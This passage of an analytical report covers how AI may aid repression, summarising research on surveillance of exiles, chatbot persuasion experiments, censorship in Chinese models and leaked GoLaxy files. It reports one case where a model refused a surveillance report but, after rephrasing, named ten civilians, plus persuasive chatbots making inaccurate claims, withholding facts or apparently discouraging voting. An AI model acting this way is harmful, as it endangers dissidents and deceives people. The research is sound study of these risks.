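There is also evidence that fear can be hard to remove. In Karpa's experiment, assuring people that encryption protected their answers had no detectable effect, although some may not have believed the assurance or may have seen little difference from the ordinary instructions. In *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty*, Rozenas and Zhukov (2019) studied Ukrainian communities hit by Stalin's famine of 1932–34. These communities behaved more loyally towards Moscow while it could credibly threaten retribution, and opposed it more when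 the threat faded. People could remain both frightened and angry for decades. This fits the idea that a bluff can collapse, but it suggests that doubts about the cameras matter less than doubts about whether anyone will still punish them.

Punishment can also provoke people immediately. Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, analysed more than 300 million tweets, along with Google searches, from around the time well-known Saudi critics were imprisoned. The prisoners criticised the government less afterwards, but their Twitter followers criticised the ruling family more, and other prominent critics carried on.

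A study of 504 people in Hong Kong, which Festic and colleagues summarise, compared political engagement on Facebook before and after the national security law took effect. It found no direct chilling effect on expression. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but they responded by protecting their privacy more carefully and became more politically engaged. The survey may have missed people who had been arrested, had left Hong Kong or were too frightened to answer.

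These results imply that a government frightens few others if it arrests people quietly, but gives people a named victim to be angry about if it publicises the arrests. A vague warning that AI reads everyone's messages avoids naming a victim, but it may stop deterring people if they never see anyone punished.

### Reaching critics abroad

Critics who leave the country are harder to arrest, so governments try to intimidate them from a distance or persuade their host countries to hand them over. Researchers call this transnational repression. The Straits Times' *‘Transnational repression’ worsened in 2025* (2026) reports that the rights group Freedom House recorded 126 incidents in 2025 and has linked at least 54 countries to the practice since 2014. Detentions and unlawful deportations made up 97 of the 126, and many involved cooperation between neighbouring governments. AI may help governments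 find exiles, but these cases depended heavily on officials willing to detain or deport them.

AI can take over some of the work of watching and harassing people. Some of the surveillance operations in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report targeted dissidents abroad. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) analyses the report for Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. It concludes that AI can replace some of the linguists, analysts and programmers such work used to require, according to anoni.net's summary of both documents, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases* (2026). AI can also turn scattered public information into reports on exiles' relationships, political leanings, whereabouts and weaknesses.

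Some of the operations got further than others. One automatically reviewed 15 to 30 or more foreign news reports a day. Another had prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts, but Anthropic found no sign that the operators had used the accounts against real people before it banned them. A third planned to flood platforms with complaints about exiled journalists, but the report doesn't say that anyone did so. Pundyk and colleagues add that the report doesn't show that any of the surveillance led to a physical attack.

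Claude refused some requests, including several for covert interrogations and for large numbers of fake personas. In one domestic surveillance case, it refused to write a report but produced guidance naming ten civilians after the user rephrased the request. In another domestic case, the operators had built a system that ran entirely on their own computers. Anthropic closed their accounts but could not switch the system off. Anthropic also had low confidence about who was behind at least one of the operations.

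Smears can isolate an exile even when nobody threatens her physically. *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) describes a deepfake video that Chinese state-linked actors reportedly spread in 2025 to discredit Rushan Abbas, who runs the US-based Campaign for Uyghurs. A convincing fake might make allies doubt her, which would weaken her campaign even if she were not afraid.

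The evidence that exiles fall silent comes mostly from interviews. In earlier Citizen Lab research, people affected by digital threats described fear and isolation, and some had censored themselves or withdrawn from activism. Interviews can explain why a particular person stopped campaigning, but they can't show how many others did, or how many would have continued if the threats hadn't involved AI. Harrison and Wisniak note that reporting such threats can be dangerous, so the people who have been silenced most may be the least likely to appear in any study.

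## What experiments show about AI changing minds and actions

A government could try to persuade its critics instead of frightening them. Experiments give good evidence that a conversation with AI can change people's opinions, and some evidence that it can change what they do a few minutes later. But nearly all of these experiments test whether AI can persuade people to support a cause, while a government that wants less dissent would often need to persuade them to give one up.

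### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. The persuasive effects below are measured against a comparison group that chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

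| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had good reason to try hard. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

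Among people who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. But the debaters had picked these topics because they expected to argue them well, so opinions on them are probably easier to change than a dissident's opinion of the rulers who jailed her brother.

### Why the AI won

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

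Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive because it fits more factual claims into a conversation. It made about 37 at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and groups that made more claims generally changed opinions more. The number of claims may not fully explain the result, since the coached debaters tied with the slowed AI despite making, judging by the study's figures, only four or five claims per conversation. Human debaters may persuade more with each claim. The researchers also suggest that long, rapid messages may give readers less chance to think of objections.

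An AI posing as an activist in a chat group has to write at a human pace to seem real, so it would lose the advantage of speed. It might still be as persuasive as a coached debating champion, and one operator could run many such AIs.

An operator might not need the largest models to persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

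The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would change a person's opinion most. When this second model chose the replies for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, Llama's effect on opinions rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o's. Someone using a small model this way could avoid the safeguards that companies build into their own services.

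AI doesn't always persuade better than people. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue for immigration in an experiment with 5,198 people. Its arguments changed opinions, but their effect was indistinguishable from that of a traditional human method of persuasion, both immediately and five weeks later. The later experiments used newer models and told them to concentrate on facts, so their results don't necessarily conflict with this one.

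### From opinions to actions

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to the canvassers gave about 7p more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

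*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested political action more directly, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI spent about seven minutes trying to get people to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, this raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which used different strategies and some newer models.

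Several of the petitions opposed government policy, and one opposed facial recognition. Signing them was a mild form of public dissent, so these experiments mostly show AI increasing dissent among people who could express it safely.

In the first experiment, participants could also raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. The AI increased the average by only 2.3 clicks, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when one petition, about child poverty, was excluded. This was the only task that required sustained effort, so AI may have less influence over actions that take more effort, though one dull task can't establish that.

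The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures (16.2 points). Helping people plan when and how they would act got more signatures (21.2 points), and an AI that could combine all the strategies got the most (23.7 points).

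Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no detectable correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions to compare, they would usually have missed a moderate correlation. They also compared conditions, not individuals, so a person's opinions may still affect what she does. Given these results, though, a large shift in survey answers, such as the one in the contest with the debaters, is a poor basis for predicting how many people would act differently.

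### Rallying supporters and discouraging opponents

The conversations changed opinions mainly among participants who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. This analysis was exploratory, so other researchers should repeat it, but the result fits the familiar political distinction between persuading people and mobilising those who already agree.

A government could use this ability to fill a square with its own supporters, which might indirectly silence opponents by making them feel outnumbered. To keep opponents at home directly, an AI would have to dissuade people who care enough to take a risk. By analogy with the petitions, it would probably work best on those who already half wanted to stay at home. But in Granovetter's model, losing the most cautious people does little to stop a protest.

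Strong loyalties also seem harder to shift than opinions on policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. American voters who talked to a chatbot for the other side moved towards its candidate by two to four points out of 100. In Canada and Poland the shift averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard so much about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Lin and colleagues point out that even the American shifts were larger than video adverts usually produce. But the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

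No published experiment appears to have had an AI try to talk people out of a protest, a strike or any other collective action. The nearest evidence also comes from the American election experiment, in which Lin and colleagues asked people how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 100. Answers rose by about 2.5 points among people who talked to a chatbot that favoured their own candidate. Among people who talked to a chatbot that favoured the other candidate, answers rose by 0.4 points for Harris supporters and 0.2 points for Trump supporters, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

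The chatbot seems to have tried to discourage some of these people from voting. In one published sample, it argued for Trump while offering to explore "why your vote might not significantly impact the outcome". At least half of the participants had said they were certain to vote, so their answers could have fallen a long way. The confidence intervals make an average drop of more than about one point unlikely. But simply talking about the election may have made people keener to vote, which could hide a small discouraging effect. In Canada and Poland, the researchers only told the chatbot not to make the other side's supporters more likely to vote, so those experiments didn't test discouragement.

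We also can't assume from the petition results that AI could discourage action as effectively. The AI could raise signing by almost 20 percentage points because many people would not otherwise have signed. If only 3% of a population would join a march, a chatbot can lower turnout by at most three points. People also signed within minutes, on a page that the researchers put in front of them. The effect of a chatbot that discourages someone from marching has to last until the day of the march, even if her friends spend the week urging her to come. Some of the methods that worked, such as helping people plan when and how to act, have no obvious equivalent for getting them to do nothing.

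In other ways, discouraging people could be easier than mobilising them, since staying at home takes no effort. In the Hong Kong experiment, learning how many others planned to march seems to have kept some students at home. A chatbot could also make a march seem more dangerous or less likely to succeed without changing anyone's opinion of the government. Nobody has measured how well this would work, and the attempt could also anger people into marching.

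### Does it help to know the person?

Amodei imagines AI that persuades people because it has come to know them over months or years. So far, experiments suggest that giving a model information about someone makes it only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models each person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions also facts such as age and party. This increased the change in opinion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point, while the average conversation changed opinions by about nine points.

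This comparison may understate how much personal information helps persuasion, because a model without a profile still gets information about its partner from what she types. Studies of single messages avoid this problem and have found similar results. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals were no more persuasive overall than untailored ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for either tailored or interactive messages.

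Some evidence does favour tailoring. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that adverts matched to people's personalities worked better than adverts that weren't. Tailoring may also matter more for getting people to act than for changing their minds. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot made supporters of one candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski, about four points more likely to say they would vote, but the effect disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot not to tailor its arguments. They found no such pattern among his opponent's supporters, so it may be due to chance.

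All of these tests used a few survey answers or a short conversation, so they provide little evidence about a chatbot that has helped someone through a divorce and knows which of her friends she trusts. A user model might also help an operator decide whom to approach, even if it doesn't improve the arguments. The petition conversations mainly prompted sympathisers to act, so a campaign that could find its inactive sympathisers would waste fewer conversations.

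### Can a model plan around what someone thinks?

Persuasive people often find out what the other person knows and wants, then choose their arguments accordingly. Psychologists call the understanding of other people's beliefs and desires "theory of mind". Moore, Cooper and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, 2025) designed a game called MindGames to test whether models can use theory of mind to plan what to say.

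In the game, a persuader and a target discuss three proposals, A, B and C. The persuader wants A and knows everything about all three. The target is missing four facts and starts out preferring C, but would choose B if it learned all of them. To win, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and withhold others. The right two depend on what the target knows and cares about. In one version of the game the persuader can see this information, and in the other it has to ask.

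At first the target was a program that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. When players could see what the target knew and wanted, OpenAI's o1-preview model won 78% of games and humans won 22%. When players had to ask the target for that information, o1-preview did no better than chance, while humans won 29%.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a newer model, o3, and then replaced the program with people. These people played a role with assigned values in one experiment and followed their own opinions in another. The table shows how often each persuader won.

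| Target | o3, had to ask | Humans, had to ask | o3, could see | Humans, could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People playing a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own opinions | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When persuading people, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders even when it had to ask people for their views, though its leads in that version weren't statistically significant. It asked almost no questions and gave a lot of information. The researchers think it also benefited because people volunteer their views and are open to kinds of persuasion that didn't work on the program.

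The 94% comes from only 18 games, so it is weak evidence that knowing people's views makes a model far more persuasive. The researchers had excluded more than half of the games in that experiment because people's first choices didn't match the preferences they had given in a survey. When they relaxed this rule, o3's results with and without information about people's views no longer differed significantly. They also built the game so that winning depends on what the target knows and values, which is less true of an ordinary political argument.

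Persuading people and working out what they think therefore seem to be partly separate abilities, so changing someone's mind doesn't show that a model understands them. o3 was poor at finding out what people believe, but it dates from April 2025, and a newer model might ask better questions. A government could also use its surveillance records to supply the information that o3 failed to ask for.

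### How accurate the claims are

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims that models made while persuading people, mostly with another AI model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. They rated 81% as accurate, but the more persuasive models and methods tended to be less accurate. When they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by about 16 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

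The false claims don't seem to explain why the models persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. Models that produce many claims may simply get more of them wrong. But people don't seem to notice the false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that it had lied or made things up.

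If an AI talks a woman out of protesting with a stream of claims she can't check, many of them false, that would be suppression under the definition used here, because it hasn't given her good reasons to change her mind. It's harder to judge an AI that says only true things but leaves out relevant facts. In MindGames, the persuader could not lie, and it won by withholding facts that would have led the target to choose something else. Similarly, a government's chatbot could give accurate figures about new hospitals without mentioning arrests.

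### How long the effects last

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after one month. Science News reports that the effects in the American election experiment were also weaker but still evident after a month.

Most of the effect disappears over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also gave participants in the donation experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much people gave this time.

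A brief effect could still matter if the conversation happens the night before a march. To suppress opposition for years, an operator would probably have to repeat the conversations. These experiments don't show whether the effects would build up or whether people would stop listening.

### Paid participants and low-cost actions

The researchers paid participants, at about £12 an hour in both 2026 studies by Hackenburg's teams. Few people may choose to spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot without pay. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the results would be the same in a real campaign.

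The human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and they had to type. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. Someone deciding whether to join a protest is likely to hear from friends and relatives who are also deciding, and they may have more influence than a chatbot that beats a debating champion.

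Participants in these experiments also risked very little, at most a few pounds or some unwanted emails from a campaign group. Someone who joins a banned march can lose her job or her freedom, and an AI that can get her to sign a petition may have much less influence over whether she marches. But if she is already afraid, the AI might need to add only a little doubt to keep her at home.

Under a harsh government, preference falsification would also make persuasion hard to measure. The British participants could safely tell the AI that they still disagreed, but a citizen who thinks a state chatbot reports her answers may pretend to be convinced.

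## From one conversation to a whole population

Experiments show how much a conversation changes the views of the people who take part. The effect on a country also depends on how many people have such conversations, how long the changes last, and how much people hear from the other side.

In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the effect of a conversation with an AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 in about ten months. If one adult in ten had a similar conversation, the national average would move by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points after ten months. Both figures would halve if half of those adults also talked to an equally persuasive AI on the other side and the two conversations cancelled out.

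Researchers pay people to talk to the AI, but a real operator has to find an audience, which is often hard. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that wrote comments about American technology policy. According to Dunya News' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026), the campaigns appeared to have little impact.

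Competition weakens persuasion further. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Jennifer Pan, who studies political communication in China, told Truex that she doubts the experimental results will carry over to elections, where every party can use the same tools and people's attention is limited. Research on ordinary campaigning supports her. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had no effect, on average, on which candidate Americans chose. Campaigns could persuade some voters months ahead, but the effect faded before election day. These experiments predate chatbots, so AI may do better.

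### When the government controls the assistant

A ruler who controls AI assistants doesn't have to find an audience, because people bring their questions to the assistants every day. He can also block rival assistants. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who wrote *Censored*, a book about Chinese censorship, told Truex that AI has made information more centralised again, much as it was when everyone watched a few television channels. China can block ChatGPT and control the remaining models, which most people will then use.

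More people are using such assistants. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite a survey of six countries, including Argentina, France and Japan, in which the share of people using generative AI weekly rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025.

China's August 2023 rules on generative AI require AI-generated content to follow "socialist core values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the nation's image. According to Ball and Hackemann, the internet regulator reportedly makes companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models give "safe" answers, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the models must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

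Pan and Xu (2026) measured these effects in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* by putting 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models refused far more often, and their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. These differences shrank on less sensitive questions, so general differences in technology or markets can't fully explain them.

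A refusal keeps information from people, but it doesn't persuade them of anything. It can also alert them to the censorship, which is harder to notice in a slanted answer. Pan told Truex that she was using DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, to plan her relatives' visit to the Great Wall when it deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket information, because Mao Zedong had come up.

Models that Beijing doesn't control can also pick up slant, because they learn from Chinese text that censors have already shaped. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of this bias in every model it tested, using a classifier that was 91% accurate at detecting sanitised text. Fortune (2026) describes a related study in *Nature*, which examined Chinese state media in an open training dataset and identified more than three million Chinese-language documents there. Fortune notes that the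 research doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. China's censorship of its own internet may influence foreign chatbots even if the government doesn't intend it to.

A government that controls an AI assistant still has to get people's attention, and people ask chatbots mostly about things other than politics. They might stop using a chatbot that kept inserting praise for the president into unrelated answers, such as help with a spreadsheet. Slanting the answers to political questions would be easier, but it would reach only the people who asked them.

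Technically skilled users can also get round the controls. Pan points out that Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with the right equipment can run a copy and remove some of the restrictions. But many people may not try. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone didn't lead the students to read politically sensitive news. When the researchers temporarily encouraged them to read it, they kept reading afterwards, and their beliefs and attitudes changed substantially. Censorship can therefore work even when it is easy to evade, if people have no particular reason to evade it.

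### A toolkit for censors

Developers use the same methods to stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb and to stop it from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, are therefore unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit".

They describe three points at which a censor can intervene. The first is before training, when developers choose the text a model learns from. Removing material then is expensive, but the model can't repeat facts it never learned unless someone supplies them later. The second is after this initial training, when developers can train the model to favor some answers and refuse others. This costs less, but users can sometimes trick the model into answering anyway, and further training can undo it. The third is while people are using the model, when a company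 can give it hidden instructions or filter its answers. This is cheap and quick, but it doesn't remove what the model has learned.

Financial Times journalists saw the last method in use when the Chinese model Yi-large gave an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replaced it with a refusal. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, reports sometimes receiving the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Private owners can use these methods too. According to Ball and Hackemann, Elon Musk had his company's model, Grok, changed to reflect his political views, apparently through hidden instructions. Some of the changes also led Grok to praise Hitler, so crude control can have results the owner may not want.

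Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop. They cite cases in which poorly aligned chatbots reportedly contributed to suicides, and warn that criminals and terrorists could do more harm with models without safeguards. Alignment methods can also protect dissidents. Claude refused to help with covert interrogations of exiles because Anthropic had trained it to refuse some requests.

Some people might prefer to leave the safeguards imperfect. Ball and Hackemann compare jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, to the VPNs people use to evade internet censorship. A jailbreak might let a student in Beijing read about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, but it might also help someone else make a weapon.

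These methods do serve whoever chooses the rules. It's less clear how much the latest alignment research adds to censorship. Much of the evidence from China involves keyword lists, refusals and output filters, and a government can also ban foreign models, as China has done. Ball and Hackemann recommend independent tests of what models suppress, and competition between models so that users have a choice. Both measures would help most where governments allow them.

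### What the GoLaxy documents show

Much of the public evidence about AI propaganda aimed at individuals comes from the leaked files of GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and monitors public opinion for government clients. An employee unhappy about pay and conditions apparently leaked the 399 pages. Vanderbilt researchers, who later analysed the Geedge leak, released them as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

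The documents give detailed evidence of profiling. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), GoLaxy's database held 170 profiles of Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. It also recorded each party's "attitude toward China". Another project aimed to sort people in the news into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 in each group.

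The evidence that GoLaxy used these profiles to persuade anyone is much weaker. The table draws on The Online Citizen and The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025).

| Project | What the documents describe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, around 2020 | Identifying about 180,000 Twitter accounts and spreading posts that played down opposition to the national security law | Unknown |
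| China's Covid restrictions | Using fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of the policy | Little apparent effect; public opposition later forced a change |
| Taiwan's 2024 election | Tracking opinion and recommending messages to exploit divisions | Beijing's least favoured party stayed in power but lost ground; experts disagree about the campaign's effect |
| AI personas for Taiwan | A plan for at least 100 personas that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese and English | No reported use |

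GoLaxy denies building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections. The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether the company had used its "Smart Propaganda System" to generate and send tailored propaganda automatically. Analysts at Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, confidently linked only four social media accounts to the company.

The researchers who released the documents make a stronger claim. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) reports that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" sophisticated AI propaganda in Hong Kong and Taiwan to shape opinion and suppress dissent. But most of the dated documents come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The Hong Kong campaign began before ChatGPT existed, so it is poor evidence that AI personas can hold convincing conversations with their targets. One of the researchers,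 Brett Goldstein, was more careful in The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, where he said that generative AI allows personas that are "in theory, tailored to the individual".

Ohlberg (2026) concludes in *Outsourcing Influence* that GoLaxy's fully autonomous systems still seem to be largely in testing. The company had trouble creating fake accounts on Western platforms and was short of money. GoLaxy claimed that its system "has already produced certain political effects", but it made this claim while seeking officials' support for the product.

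Ohlberg also shows that GoLaxy is one of many companies in a large market. In 2016, China's central government made public bodies responsible for responding promptly to online criticism, and since then even hospitals and tax offices have bought software to track it. Most of this industry works inside China, where it can combine propaganda with censorship. Failures on Western platforms are therefore weak evidence of how well the same methods work in China, where critics find it harder to reply.

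### Propaganda that doesn't need to persuade

Propaganda could reduce dissent by convincing people that the government is good, by showing them that it is strong, or by keeping them from noticing or finding criticism. AI would affect each of these differently.

*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that many modern dictators survive mainly by convincing the public that they are competent, rather than by terrorising it. They still have to censor or buy off the better-informed minority who can see their failures. AI could help these dictators by giving each citizen a plausible explanation for why bread costs more this year and answering her objections, but only if she trusts the source. Truex's unpublished research suggests that Chinese readers of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, know that it is propaganda and allow for its bias. They might also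 allow for a state chatbot's bias, though this is harder when the bias changes from one user to the next.

*Propaganda as Signaling* (Huang, 2015) explains why governments produce propaganda that few people believe. A government that can make everyone sit through dull political lessons shows that it is firmly in control. Huang found that Chinese students who had received more political education were no more satisfied with the political system, but they thought the government was stronger and were less willing to take part in dissent. This is a correlation, so the lessons may not have caused the difference. AI could weaken this signal, because producing large numbers of loyal posts no longer takes much political power. But if every AI assistant in the country refuses to answer the same questions, each refusal might remind people how far the government's control extends.

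In *Censored* (2018), Roberts describes how the Chinese government also floods the internet with distracting material, especially during a crisis. The material doesn't have to be false or persuasive. If a thousand cheerful posts about a local festival push down one post about a strike, fewer people learn about the strike. Chinese bot networks have tried to drown out news of protests in China on Western social media. Ohlberg notes that even simple networks can censor by flooding forums at sensitive moments.

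AI makes flooding much cheaper, although flooding has never depended entirely on paid staff. The Communist Youth League alone has organised about 20 million part-time volunteers to post comments. If people start asking assistants for news instead of reading social media, the posts will matter mainly as training data for the next models. Roberts told Truex that Russia already seems to be publishing large numbers of websites to get them into training data.

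Persuasion experiments are most relevant to Guriev and Treisman's account. But a chatbot could reduce dissent without changing anyone's opinion of the government, by making the government look powerful or making a protest harder to find out about.

### Could years with a personal AI amount to brainwashing?

Amodei's prediction that AI could bring most people to adopt any ideology depends on months or years of contact. The best argument for it is that people would come to trust the AI. Suppose a woman asks her assistant about her mortgage, her daughter's rash and a job application, and it is nearly always right. When it later tells her that a protest organiser is a fraud, she has little reason to treat this claim differently. If she checks, she may use the same assistant, or read articles that other people wrote with its help. She would also find it hard to give up the assistant if everyone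 at work relied on one. The AI could persuade her without being unusually eloquent, because she would depend on it for most of what she knew about the subject.

Direct evidence is scarce. Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found that heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may use chatbots more. Four weeks is also short, and the researchers weren't testing whether the chatbot could change political beliefs.

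Schools offer better evidence about the effects of years of one-sided teaching. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied new textbooks that reached Chinese provinces in different years. Students who had used them viewed China's government more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended, but the evidence that they behaved differently was mixed. Sustained, state-controlled teaching can therefore change attitudes, but this result falls far short of showing that it can instil any ideology in most people.

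Short experiments can't settle the question either. Suppose a person has one conversation a month, each adds nine points (the average in the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), and 60% of the total fades every month, roughly as GPT-4o's effect did. The total effect would be 9 + 3.6 + 1.44 and so on, which levels off at 15 points no matter how many years the conversations continue.

But the effect seems to fade more slowly over time. In the ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, about 15% of the AI's effect remained, whereas a steady loss of 60% a month would have left almost nothing. If each conversation permanently added 15% of nine points, five years of monthly conversations would add about 80 points. Both calculations assume that the effects add up and that the person keeps listening. She might get bored, or the tenth conversation might repeat what the first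 taught her.

Sceptics have other reasons to doubt that the effect would be so large. The experiments found that tailoring messages adds little on average, though Roberts notes that it could still matter for a few important people. Pan thinks people may become more suspicious instead of more trusting. Social media users already ask whether what they see is AI, and someone who can't tell which sources are honest may learn less from all of them. Voters and politicians have also long depended on biased experts without believing everything they say. But they could compare experts, which is harder for someone whose government controls every assistant.

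A government could reduce dissent without giving people a new ideology. Truex asked Pan whether a government could learn enough about someone to send the message that would calm them down just before a protest. Pan thought this was possible and probably coming, but did not know how well it would work. Even so, an assistant that left out news of protests for years would need much less advanced AI than brainwashing would, and users might never notice.

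### How AI could help dissenters

The same abilities can make dissent easier, as the petition experiments showed. AI can also inform people. In British trials, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people learned roughly as much from discussing political issues with a chatbot as from searching the internet. The participants lived in a democracy and used models that their government didn't control, so the result is less likely to hold for a censored assistant.

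Roberts suggests that AI could do some of the work of civil society organisations, many of which the Chinese government has shut down or weakened over the past 15 to 20 years. A few people could use it to search millions of government documents for signs of corruption, or for evidence to use in court against a local authority. They would not need an office, a large staff or regular meetings that the police could watch. AI translation and editing could also help a small group of exiles reach readers in several countries. These uses could help groups with little money more than ministries, which can already afford analysts and translators.

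Finding out about corruption doesn't by itself make people protest, however, and a court that takes orders from the government may ignore the evidence. Organisers still have to trust one another and decide who will take which risks. But AI could affect participation by telling people how many others share their complaint, which they may not know if people hide their real views in public (preference falsification). A group could use it to collect complaints that neighbours had made separately and show that hundreds of them objected to the same decision.

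Whether a dissident can use an AI model safely depends on who runs it. If she uses a state-approved assistant, her questions may identify her to the police. A foreign service may be safer, but her government can block it, and the company can close her account. She could avoid these problems by running an open-weight model on her own computer. The police could still seize the computer, though, and she would need the skill to remove any censorship built into the model.

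## What current evaluations of persuasion and manipulation measure

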